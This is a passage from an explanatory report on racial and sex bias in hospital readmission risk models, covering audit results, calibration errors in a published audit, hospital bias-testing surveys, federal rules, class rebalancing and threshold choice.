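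The gaps also shrank as the share of Black patients in a hospital rose. In Maryland, this was clearest in hospitals where more than half the patients were Black. In Florida hospitals above that same share, the gaps for LACE and HOSPITAL reversed. For both versions of the Medicare measure, the gaps widened again in the few Florida hospitals where more than 60% of patients were Black, which Wang and colleagues attribute to small numbers.

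In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were similar for White and Black patients, which makes the score look fair, but both rates were above average. A small gap between groups therefore doesn't show that care is good. A vendor's statewide or national audit also may not describe a particular hospital's patients.

### Why Wang and colleagues distrust the gaps

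Wang and colleagues warn against reading a higher FNR as proof that White patients lose out, or a higher FPR as proof that support for Black patients is wasted. They attribute the differences mainly to how the groups use hospitals, citing research in which White and better-off patients tended to overuse care, while Black and disadvantaged patients tended to put it off. Someone who goes to hospital readily may return despite a low predicted risk, which counts as a false negative, while someone predicted to return who stays away despite being ill counts as a false positive.

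They did not measure overuse or delayed care, so this remains a hypothesis. Readmission rates alone can produce gaps of the size they found. But the hypothesis could be partly right, because differences in the use of care would also change readmission rates.

Their other explanations concern the records:

- The databases leave out admissions in other states, and a high percentage of Maryland's patients go to neighbouring states for care.
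- Doctors and hospitals differ in how many diagnoses they record. In Florida, White patients had an average of 13.3 diagnoses per stay and Black patients 11.7, although Black patients scored higher on an index of serious chronic illness.
- Black patients more often went to major teaching hospitals, which may be better at preventing readmissions. A flagged patient who stays well because of good follow-up counts as a false alarm.

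The last explanation can't account for much in Maryland, where major teaching hospitals treated 19.3% of Black patients and 17.6% of White patients. It is more plausible in Florida, where the figures were 16.0% and 10.2%.

A hospital might respond to the higher FPR by cutting support for Black and low-income patients, even though they had more chronic illness and longer stays. The PPV, the share of patients flagged by LACE who were readmitted, was about 25% for Black patients and 24% for White patients in Maryland, and 32% and 27% in Florida. Black patients had more false alarms because LACE flagged more of them, and those flags were at least as reliable as the flags for White patients.

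Wang and colleagues recommend using such gaps to compare models and decide where to investigate. They consider exact equality too strict a target because forcing it on imperfect data can reduce accuracy or create gaps for other groups. They found FNR and FPR the most informative measures because together they show the direction of a gap. The total error rate, which they also used, was higher for Black and low-income patients in every test, but it doesn't separate missed patients from false alarms.

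### Errors in the calibration results

The published numbers don't support the audit's claims that the modified HOSPITAL score was the best calibrated and that calibration was better for White and higher-income patients.

The evidence for both is a table of 40 Brier scores, all identical to the misclassification rates in another table. For the HOSPITAL score in Maryland, for example, the two figures match at 0.17 overall, 0.17 for White patients and 0.19 for Black patients. The calculation probably used the yes-or-no flag instead of a predicted probability. The squared difference between flag and outcome is then 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one, so the average is the share of wrong decisions.

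A real Brier score would probably be much lower. Assigning every patient in Maryland the state's average risk of 11.3% would give a Brier score of 0.10. HOSPITAL ranks first in the table largely because it flagged the fewest patients, and by this measure a risk score that flagged nobody would rank above it, with 0.11.

The second problem is the interpretation of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into groups (usually ten) by predicted risk and compares the expected number of readmissions in each group with the actual number. A low P value is evidence that the two differ. Every P value in the table is below 0.001, which signals poor fit, yet Wang and colleagues describe this as "excellent goodness of fit". The P values don't show how poor the fit is, because with hundreds of thousands of patients even a trivial mismatch gives a very low P value.

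Comparing "predicted" and observed readmission rates has a similar weakness. For LACE and HOSPITAL, the predicted rate is the share of patients flagged, which a hospital could change by moving the threshold. Wang and colleagues say LACE overestimated readmissions in Maryland because it flagged 14.5% of patients and 11.3% came back, but the 14.5% isn't a forecast of how many will return.

One of the significance tests must also be wrong. The paper gives a P value of 0.41 for LACE's 10-point FNR gap in Maryland, which would mean chance could easily explain the gap. But the gap is based on about 115,000 readmissions of White patients and 80,000 of Black patients, so its standard error should be about 0.2 points.

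The error rates seem sound because, for LACE and HOSPITAL, they agree with the reported flag rates and readmission rates, apart from rounding. Wang and colleagues' findings on missed cases and false alarms therefore hold, but their audit does not establish whether the scores are well calibrated for each group.

### A checklist for finding bias before an audit

Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had looked for possible causes of bias without testing patient data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 questions covering six ways bias can enter a model. They include whether the predicted outcome is a good stand-in for patients' needs, whether some groups have more missing data, and whether staff might respond differently to the same score.

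They applied the questions to four readmission models, including LACE and HOSPITAL, which were among the most studied. They added HATRIX because its developers had validated it repeatedly over two and a half years, and the Johns Hopkins ACG system because it is one of the most widely used commercial products for estimating patients' risk. One researcher assessed each model, and at least two others checked the answers.

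LACE and HOSPITAL raised the most concerns, partly because they use so few inputs. ACG had the most unanswered questions, and HATRIX had the fewest causes for concern. None of the validation studies the team found for these models had compared Black with White patients, or patients of different socioeconomic status. The 2024 audit made these comparisons for LACE and HOSPITAL but did not test HATRIX or ACG.

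Some of the concerns also apply to women and men. The ACG models were developed on insurance claims, but many hospitals run them on EHR data. The EHR records every prescription a doctor writes, while a claim exists only if the patient collects it. If one group leaves more prescriptions uncollected, the model will misestimate that group's risk when run on EHR data. Hospitals also define an unplanned readmission in different ways, and some simply count any admission through the emergency department. No research had tested how changing the data source or the definition affects different groups.

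Support can be unfair even when the score is fair. One readmission model's score matched enrolment in the prevention programme for only 65% of patients. For the rest, staff were using their own judgment or other criteria. An auditor who compares only which patients the score flags would miss any difference in whom staff chose to help.

The checklist can show where to look for a gap but can't measure it. Using more inputs doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, either. The Medicare measure, applied with its published weights, used over 100 variables but had larger FNR gaps by race than HOSPITAL in both states. This comparison is rough because the two used different thresholds.

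### How many hospitals test for bias

The best US figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, a 2025 study of the 2023 responses by Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run both checks.

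The school summarises the 44% as "less than half of hospitals", which probably makes the situation sound worse than it was. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief on the same survey, reports that 44% of hospitals had tested *all or most* of their models and another 29% had tested some or a few. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, another study of this survey, also counts a hospital as testing only if it tested most or all of its models.

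By 2024, 57% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested all or most of them for bias, and 17% had tested some or a few. The share that had tested any rose only from 73% to 74%, so the progress came from hospitals testing more of their models. Another 21% didn't know, which leaves about 5% that said they had tested none. Since 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, about 40% of *all* hospitals used them and had tested most or all of them for bias.

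The increase was very uneven.

| Hospitals that tested all or most models for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Using the leading EHR vendor | 45% | 64% |
| Using another EHR vendor | 42% | 45% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Non-profit | 38% | 55% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |

Independent hospitals made almost no progress. The figure for for-profit hospitals may be high because a few large chains gave the same answer for all their hospitals. In each year, the share of for-profit hospitals that had tested for bias equaled the share that had tested for accuracy.

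A hospital can say yes to this question without having compared women and men. The survey's example of a bias test is equal false positive rates "across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". A hospital that compared only false positive rates by race, and not missed cases, could truthfully say it had tested all its models. The survey also relies on one person's account at each hospital, usually the chief information officer's, and only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024.

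The survey's questions about testing also cover all models together, so the answers are not specific to readmission models. Readmission risk is listed as an example of using models to find high-risk outpatients, which 87% of hospitals with predictive models did in 2024.

Newer figures cover use but not bias testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that in the 2025 survey, 69% of hospitals used predictive models and 59% used AI to find high-risk outpatients. The 69% isn't evidence of a fall from 71%, because the two analyses treated "don't know" answers differently.

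Some health systems check their models by sex. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an audit at UC Davis Health in California, whose model predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over 12 months. The team compared predicted with actual unplanned admissions and emergency visits by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. This comparison checks calibration, so it doesn't show whether the model misses a larger share of cases among women than among men.

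### What federal rules require

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination, including by sex, in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to cover a readmission score. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (November 2026), a commentary on hospital AI, described this rule as the only minimum federal requirement left for many tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review as medical devices.

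The rule doesn't specify which error rate to compare or how large a gap is too large. Hospitals' duty under the rule to look for risky tools also depends on the tools' inputs. LACE and HOSPITAL don't use race, sex or age, so a hospital could easily leave them off its list, even though the general ban still covers them. Yet their FNRs differed by 7 to 12 points between White and Black patients.

In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The health policy organisation KFF examines the change in *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. One example would be a gap caused by using the same threshold for everyone. Title VI covers race, colour and national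 origin but not sex, so the change doesn't settle how HHS would treat an unintended gap between women and men under Section 1557.

Separate rules cover companies that sell EHR software. Since January 2025, these companies have had to manage the risks of any predictive tool included in their certified software and give users 31 pieces of information about it, often called a model card. These include the patients the tool is meant for, its training data, its known risks, and how its developer validated and monitors it. This information matters because 80% of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 had at least one from their EHR developer.

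Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, published the change on 28 October in the HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC's proposal, also titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The published rule removes 14 and, as proposed, drops the model card.

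According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for dropping the cards were that clinicians rarely opened them, compliance was costly, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of public comments opposed dropping the cards, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

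That objection seems right for readmission models. An auditor who finds a gap needs a description of the training data, even if a nurse arranging home visits doesn't. Bias testing rose between 2023 and 2024, before the model-card requirement took effect, so hospitals may keep testing without the requirement. But they will have less to compare their results with unless they follow Nonalgorithmic's advice and use their contracts to make vendors provide the same 31 items and update them whenever they change the model.

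## How does the rarity of readmission distort the model and the audit?

When only one patient in nine returns within 30 days, a model can be right about most patients without finding any who need help. Researchers often respond by rebalancing the training data so that returning patients, as a group, count as much as everyone else. This rarely helps the model rank patients by risk, and it usually inflates the predicted risks. It can also hide the choice of threshold, which strongly affects how many women and men the hospital misses. A hospital can generally get the same benefit by lowering the threshold instead.

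### Measures that change with the readmission rate

In the Dutch database, 9.8% of women and 12.2% of men were readmitted, so a model that flagged nobody would be 90.2% accurate for women and 87.8% accurate for men.

Several other measures depend on the readmission rate. Suppose a model has the same error rates for women and men, missing 60% of the patients who return and wrongly flagging 20% of those who don't.

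| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 76.1% | 75.1% | +1.0 |
| PPV | 17.9% | 21.7% | −3.9 |
| F1 score | 0.247 | 0.282 | −0.035 |

Accuracy is higher for women, while PPV and F1 are higher for men. The Brier score is also better for women, as it was in the Dutch audit. On test data balanced to 50% readmissions, the same model would have a PPV of 67%.

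By definition, FNR, FPR and AUC do not depend on the readmission rate, but FNR and FPR still tend to differ between women and men when one sex has fewer high-risk patients.

### How researchers rebalance the data

Suppose the training data cover 1,000 patients, of whom 110 came back. Researchers commonly use one of four methods:

- Random undersampling keeps the 110 returning patients and a random 110 of the other 890. The model learns from 220 patients instead of 1,000.
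- Random oversampling draws repeatedly from the 110 returning patients until there are 890 of them. Each one appears about eight times.
- SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, adds 780 artificial returning patients. The software takes a real returning patient, finds the five most similar returning patients, picks one of the five at random, and places a new patient at a random point between the two.
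- Class weights leave the data alone but make each returning patient count 8.1 times as much during training (890 divided by 110).

For example, SMOTE might start from a 70-year-old with two earlier admissions and move 30% of the way towards an 80-year-old with four. The artificial patient is 73 and has had 2.6 earlier admissions. Categories cause more trouble because, if the data code women as 0 and men as 1, a patient 30% of the way from a woman to a man has a sex of 0.3. Researchers can round such values or use a version of SMOTE for mixed data. Otherwise, a tree-based model could learn that any value between 0 and 1 means a readmission, which is useless because no real patient has such a value.

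Rebalancing is common in readmission research. *Evaluating machine learning algorithms to Predict 30-day Unplanned REadmission (PURE)* combined SMOTE with undersampling to raise the share of readmitted patients in its urology data from 10% to 36%. *Prediction of hospital readmission of multimorbid patients using machine learning models* compared many methods and preferred random undersampling based on F1 and AUC, neither of which measures calibration. *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions* kept its data at the original 11% readmission rate, partly to avoid distorting the links between patients' records and readmission.

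### What balancing does to predicted risk

A patient's odds of returning are the overall odds multiplied by a factor for the patient's record:

patient's odds = p/(1 − p) × (frequency of such records among patients who return ÷ frequency among those who don't)

A patient's odds of readmission are the overall odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's record. At a readmission rate of 11%, the overall odds are 0.11/0.89, or 0.124, and balancing the classes raises them to 1. Random undersampling and oversampling leave the second factor unchanged on average, because they select patients at random within each outcome group. Every patient's odds are therefore multiplied by 8.1. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.02, which gives a predicted risk of 67%. Class weights have the same effect in a model that fits the weighted data well. Piccininni, Wechsung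 and colleagues derive this relation and a correction that reverses it in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*.

| True risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 20% |
| 9.8% (average for Dutch women) | 47% |
| 12.2% (average for Dutch men) | 53% |
| 20% | 67% |

At a threshold of 50%, the hospital flags a man with the average male risk but not a woman with the average female risk, although their true risks differ by only 2.4 percentage points. Applying a threshold of 11% to the original scores would produce the same two decisions. Rebalancing builds that threshold into the model, so staff may not realise that anyone chose it.

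The difference can be much larger in other groups of patients. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, studied 7,570 urology patients in Amsterdam. Within 30 days, 5.9% of the women and 12.5% of the men were readmitted. Balancing would turn these averages into scores of about 36% for women and 56% for men. The paper doesn't report errors by sex, but its logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77. The bell-curve formula that reproduced the veterans' gap projects that a balanced model with that AUC and a 50% cutoff would miss 52% of women's readmissions and 23% of men's.

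### Balancing women and men separately

Researchers can also balance the data within each sex. In the Dutch data, balancing each group so that half its patients were readmitted would multiply women's predicted odds of readmission by 9.2 and men's by 7.2, as long as the model uses sex as an input. A woman and a man who both have a true risk of 11% would then score 53% and 47%, and a hospital that flags patients above 50% would flag only the woman.

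A 50% cutoff now corresponds to a true risk of 9.8% for women and 12.2% for men. For a model with the Dutch AUC of 0.63, the formula gives an FNR of 41% for both sexes. If the researchers had balanced women and men together, the FNR gap between them would have been 20 percentage points. The hospital would have closed that gap by giving women a lower threshold, and the scores would overestimate risk more for women than for men. An auditor who looked only at error rates might conclude instead that the model had improved at recognising women at risk.

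### A likely example from Boston

Rebalancing may explain why two of the three models in Adisa's audit had much worse Brier scores than a constant prediction would, although both ranked patients better than chance. In the test set, 18.06% of admissions led to a readmission, and predicting that risk for every patient would produce a Brier score of 0.148.

| Model | AUC | Reported Brier score | Expected if fully balanced |
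|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.675 | 0.224 | 0.227 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.696 | 0.217 | 0.221 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.689 | 0.146 | 0.223 |

Adisa gave returning patients extra weight through the scale_pos_weight setting but doesn't state its value. Full balancing would multiply the predicted odds of readmission by 4.5. The last column gives estimates of the resulting Brier scores, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before. The estimates for logistic regression and XGBoost are close to the reported scores, so reweighting is probably the cause. Confirming this would require results without the weights, which Adisa doesn't report.

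LightGBM's scores seem to have changed much less. Its best cutoff was 0.2285, fairly near the average risk, whereas full balancing would have moved it to about 0.5. But its Brier score was barely better than that of a model with no information about individual patients. A well-calibrated model with the same AUC should score about 0.137.

Adisa audited only LightGBM for fairness, so reweighting probably had little effect on the reported results for women and men. It could matter a great deal if a hospital chose XGBoost for its higher AUC and kept the 0.2285 cutoff. If reweighting fully balanced the classes, that cutoff would correspond to a true risk of about 6%, and the hospital would flag roughly nine in ten patients. Adisa nevertheless describes XGBoost's probabilities as calibrated.

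### What experiments have found

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 24 situations, with 2,000 training datasets for each, and fitted logistic regressions with and without rebalancing the classes. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and it made predicted risks far too high.

They measured the excess with the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the predicted log-odds to make predictions right on average. The formula above implies an intercept of −2.2 when 10% of patients have the outcome and −4.6 when 1% do. In the simulations, the median intercepts were −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%.

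Real patient data show the same shift. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. In one dataset, 11.1% of patients with chest pain had obstructive coronary artery disease, close to a typical readmission rate. Random oversampling left the AUC of a logistic regression at 0.76 but raised its Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201. The calibration intercept was −2.08, meaning the predicted odds were eight times too high.

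The effect on tree-based models varies more. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that the average difference between predicted and actual risk across five public datasets was 5.2 percentage points without rebalancing, 5.8 with class weights, 6.1 with SMOTE and 18.6 with undersampling. The small increases with class weights and SMOTE are weak evidence that these methods do little harm to readmission models, because in four of the five datasets the rarer outcome made up 24% to 35% of cases. The undersampling figure depends heavily on the fifth dataset, which had only 34 cases of the rarer outcome, so undersampling left the models too few examples to learn from.

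Researchers can often correct the scores afterwards. For random undersampling, dividing the odds by the known factor largely reverses the shift. Liu found that this doesn't work for SMOTE, because artificial patients also change how common each kind of record is. Recalibrating SMOTE's scores on separate data reduced the average error from 6.1 points to 2.1. But *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that recalibration did not always correct the scores.

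A better ranking of patients would justify the effort, but rebalancing has not consistently produced one. Liu found a higher AUC with SMOTE, 0.867 against 0.850. Across the ten clinical datasets, however, Andersen and colleagues found a median change of −0.01 with SMOTE and no systematic gain from any method. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, compared SMOTE with no rebalancing on 42 prediction tasks, using two strong tree-based methods, and found a median AUC difference of zero for both.

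There is less evidence on how oversampling affects gaps between groups. Intharah and colleagues searched medical research for studies that compared disparities with and without oversampling, and found five. Four of the studies found no harm, and one found mixed effects. Intharah and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

Such comparisons can mislead if they use the same cutoff before and after rebalancing. In the Dutch example, an unbalanced model with a 50% cutoff misses almost every readmission in both sexes, so the FNR gap is zero. Rebalancing all patients together produces a gap of 20 points, although the model still ranks patients in the same order. With other data or another cutoff, the gap could shrink instead. A fairer test would flag the same number of patients with each model and then compare the errors.

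### The case for rebalancing

The usual argument for rebalancing is that a model trained on the original data misses the rare outcome. In *Machine Learning Readmission Risk Modeling*, a study of children with a readmission rate of 3.7%, sensitivity fell drastically when the researchers left out SMOTE. In the urology study, rebalancing raised the sensitivity of logistic regression from 9% to 66% with undersampling and to 72% with SMOTE. Welvaars and colleagues conclude that rebalancing may make readmission predictions more useful, even though it distorts the predicted risks.

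Lowering the cutoff would probably have achieved much the same as rebalancing the data. When only 4% or 10% of patients return, a 50% cutoff flags hardly anyone, however well the model ranks them. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared the two methods using data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. With a 50% cutoff, logistic regression detected 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the cutoff to 19.2% or rebalancing the data raised detection to 69% to 75%, but reduced the share of benign tumours cleared to 74% to 78%.

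Welvaars and colleagues also report large gains in AUC for some models, such as a rise from 0.82 to 0.93 for random forests with SMOTE. A change of threshold can't explain these gains, but they seem to have measured the results on rebalanced data. Their undersampled logistic regression had a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 70%. If 10% of patients return, those figures require an FPR of about 3% and imply an AUC near 0.95. If half return, the implied AUC is about 0.76, close to the reported 0.77. At the true rate, that model's PPV would be about 21%.

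Testing on SMOTE data can also inflate the AUC, because an artificial patient in the training data may be a near copy of a patient in the test data. The random forest's AUC was only 0.83 with undersampling, which creates no artificial patients.

A better argument for undersampling is that it makes training on a very large database faster, which is partly why *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults* used it. The test data kept the natural readmission rate, so the results still describe ordinary patients. A hospital could safely use a model trained this way after correcting its predicted risks.

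Others justify rebalancing by the harm of missing a patient. *A predictive analytics approach to reducing avoidable hospital readmission* (2014) gave returning patients eight times the weight of others because missed cases are usually worse than false alarms. A hospital with well-calibrated scores can apply the same judgment through its threshold instead. If a missed case is eight times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag patients whose risk is above 1 in 9, or 11%. The 2014 paper reports that its predicted risks still matched actual rates, so weights don't inflate every model's scores, and researchers have to check whether they inflated theirs.

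Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of SMOTE in full. Only two assessed calibration, and only nine compared SMOTE with class weights or a better threshold. Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, researchers who rebalance their data should explain why and how they did so, and report any recalibration.

### Choosing a threshold

The table compares four ways to set a threshold for a well-calibrated model, assuming the Dutch readmission rates, an AUC of 0.63, and equal numbers of women and men. The error rates come from the bell-curve formula, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

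| Rule | Threshold | Flagged: women, men | FNR: women, men | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software default | 50% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0 |
| Youden's index | 11% | 32%, 53% | 52%, 31% | +20 |
| Room for one patient in five | 14.6% | 13%, 27% | 77%, 58% | +19 |
| Costs and savings | 20% | 3%, 8% | 94%, 85% | +9 |

The default 50% cutoff has no clinical justification here. It can seem to work when the outcome is common, as in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026), where roughly a third of the 1,000 simulated patients were readmitted. At that cutoff, logistic regression found 71% of women's readmissions and 45% of men's.

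Alu and colleagues generated their data so that men were less likely to return than otherwise identical women, so even an accurate model with one threshold would miss a larger share of men's readmissions. They call the gap a bias against men, but only part of it comes from a faulty estimate. The model exaggerated the effect of sex, giving it a coefficient of −0.73 when the true value was −0.30.

Davis and colleagues and Adisa used thresholds that maximize Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In a well-calibrated model, this threshold equals the average risk, so it flags the same patients as a balanced model with a 50% cutoff. Using it means accepting 8 false alarms to catch one more returning patient when the readmission rate is 11%, and 26 at the children's rate of 3.7%. Missing a child's readmission isn't three times as harmful just because readmission is rarer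 among children, so maximizing Youden's index is a poor way to decide who gets a home visit.

A threshold based on costs addresses that question directly, but it needs accurate risks. In the earlier example, follow-up cost $300 and saved $1,500 times the patient's risk, so the threshold was 20%. If the hospital applied that threshold to balanced scores, it would flag everyone with a true risk above 3% and spend $300 on some patients to save an expected $45. In the Dutch example, it would flag more than 99% of both women and men. The hospital would miss almost nobody, so an audit of error rates would find almost no gap between them.

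A hospital with room for a fixed number of patients flags those with the highest scores. Inflating everyone's odds equally doesn't change who is flagged, because the order of the scores stays the same. Balancing women and men separately moves women up the list relative to men with the same true risk, so it does affect who is flagged.

This is the most realistic rule for a hospital with a fixed number of nurses, and an auditor should measure the gap at the threshold it produces. The hospital can use costs to judge whether it has the right number of nurses. In the table, the last patients to get a visit have a risk of 14.6%, and $300 of care saves an expected $219. The hospital may still think the visits worthwhile, because the $219 leaves out the harm to a patient who has to come back.

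## What do large numbers of clinical features do to the comparison?

With enough clinical features, a model can distinguish most women from most men even without the sex column, and an auditor has more trouble judging which women and men are alike. More features might also improve the predictions and so narrow the gap in missed cases between women and men. None of the readmission audits described so far tested this by adding features and recounting the missed cases for each sex. Deleting the sex column seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but it can leave predicted risks too high for one sex and too low for the other.

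### From a record to half a million columns

LACE has four inputs, and Adisa's models had 26. In their 2020 study at Stanford, Pfohl and colleagues turned the records of 198,644 patients into 539,823 columns.

The software created a yes-or-no column for every diagnosis, drug order, procedure, device, type of visit and laboratory test. It repeated these columns for up to ten periods before the admission, ranging from the last four hours to any time in the past. Each laboratory test had one column for whether the patient took it, two for results above or below the normal range, and five for where the result ranked among all patients' results. A single test, such as haemoglobin, could therefore fill 80 columns.

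Nearly all of these columns are 0 for any one patient. The hypothetical 74-year-old with heart failure would have a 1 for each of her diagnoses, her earlier admissions and her low haemoglobin. A 0 can mean that she doesn't have an illness, that no doctor looked for it, or that the diagnosis is in another hospital's records.

At Stanford, 4.5% of the women and 5.7% of the men came back within 30 days. That is about 10,000 readmissions, or one for every 54 columns. With so many columns, some will correlate with readmission by chance, so researchers usually limit the model with a penalty on its weights.

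### Deleting the sex column does not remove sex

The simplest attempt at fairness is to delete the sex column. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* calls this "fairness through unawareness" and considers it ineffective, because other columns are often closely related to the deleted one. A pregnancy code or a drug for an enlarged prostate reveals a patient's sex almost with certainty.

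Ordinary test results can also reveal a patient's sex. Gladding, Ayar and colleagues (2021), in *A machine learning PROGRAM to identify COVID-19 and other diseases*, predicted sex from one blood count per patient in New Zealand. Haemoglobin was the most useful measurement. Liao, Voldman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, used 108 series of laboratory results, vital signs and treatments from intensive care in Boston, without diagnosis codes.

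| Information used to predict sex | AUC |
|---|---|
| One blood count | 0.83 |
| 108 intensive-care series, Boston | 0.86 |
| Inner layers of models never given sex, Boston | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| The same inner layers, other US hospitals | 0.65 to 0.73 |

If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.86 means guessing the sex of about 77 in 100 patients correctly.

For the third row, Liao and colleagues trained models to predict death or organ failure from the 108 series, then used the intermediate values these models computed to predict sex. The lower AUCs at other hospitals suggest some of the clues to sex are specific to Boston's patients or practices.

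In *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention*, Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also recovered sex from models built on three intensive-care databases. Scrambling the input data made sex 20% to 31% harder to predict, but it also made the models 2% to 22% worse at their main task. Even deliberate erasure can fail. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), sex was still predictable from one chest X-ray model after erasure, with an AUC of 0.994.

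A model that contains information about sex doesn't necessarily use it. Liao and colleagues added sex, age, race and 15 illnesses to a model of organ failure, and its error didn't fall. When they penalised large weights, the weights on these additions shrank by a factor of at least 100. They conclude that the 108 series already contained the information, but the result would be the same if the additions didn't help to predict organ failure. Because both explanations are possible, an auditor who finds a weight near zero on the sex column can't conclude that the model ignores sex.

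### Penalties remove what matters to few patients

LASSO, the method behind the Dutch regression, chooses weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Many weights become exactly zero, which removes those columns from the model.

For a linear version of LASSO, the rule is simple enough to work out by hand. Let q be the share of patients with a code and b the amount by which the code raises the risk of readmission. If the code is unrelated to the other columns, and λ applies to half the mean squared error, LASSO keeps the code only if:

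b × q × (1 − q) > λ

Suppose a hospital has 9,000 male and 1,000 female patients, close to the split among the veterans. One condition occurs only in men and another only in women. Each affects 5% of the patients of that sex and raises their risk of readmission from 8% to 18%. The researchers set λ to 0.002.

| | Men's condition | Women's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 450 | 50 |
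| b × q × (1 − q) | 0.0043 | 0.0005 |
| In the final model? | Yes | No |
| True risk with the condition | 18% | 18% |
| Predicted risk with the condition | 13.6% | 8.3% |

With a threshold of 12%, the hospital flags the 450 men and none of the women. It misses 89% of the men's readmissions and all of the women's. The readmission rate is 8.5% for both sexes, so it can't explain this gap.

Many programs put all columns on a common scale before applying the penalty, which cuts the advantage of the men's code from about 9:1 to 3:1. A smaller λ would keep the women's code, but in a file with half a million columns it would also keep many codes that match readmission only by chance. Researchers usually choose the λ that predicts best for all patients together, and nine in ten patients here are men.

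Features that both sexes share can cause a similar problem. *Temporal trajectories of real-life hospital laboratory data measured during usual care* followed patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly. Higher HDL and LDL cholesterol were associated with a lower risk of death only in women, and higher bilirubin was associated with a higher risk only in men. With the 9,000 men and 1,000 women above, a model would give a weight of about 1 point to a test result that changed risk by 10 points in women and not at all in men, even before any penalty.

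The same study also lists iron, white blood cells and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, as significant in only one sex. But a direct comparison found no significant difference between women and men for these three. Researchers who add a separate weight for every feature that is significant in only one sex would therefore add some they don't need.

### Tests that nobody ordered

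A patient's record includes a test result only if someone ordered the test. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three reasons why results are missing more often in some groups. Patients may have less access to care. Guidelines may rely on symptoms typical of another group. For example, women with heart failure more often report fatigue and men more often report chest pain, so a rule based on chest pain leads to fewer tests for women. Doctors may also order a test only when they expect an abnormal result.

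Hospital data on heart disease show fewer tests for women:

- Among emergency patients with a suspected heart attack and a low first troponin result, the counts in *Single vs Serial Measurements of Cardiac Troponin Level* imply that 46.8% of women and 50.1% of men had a repeat test.
- In a Polish study of children and young adults with suspected heart inflammation, *Sex Differences in Incidence, Clinical Characteristics and Outcomes*, doctors measured troponin in 27% of females and 40% of males.
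- In Sweden, according to *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay*, 56% of women and 67% of men with suspected acute coronary disease had an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

These are raw rates, so they don't show that women received worse care. Women also don't always have fewer tests. *Trends and between-Physician Variation in Laboratory Testing* found that men's odds of having a laboratory test in Swiss general practice were 13% lower than women's. If 20% of women's visits led to a test, about 18% of men's would.

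The differences can affect a model's predictions because whether a patient had a test can help predict the outcome. Jeanselme and colleagues cite research in which it was more closely related to the outcome than the test result was. If a model counted having a troponin test as a warning sign, it would raise the scores of 40 in 100 of the young Polish men and 27 in 100 of the young women, whatever their results.

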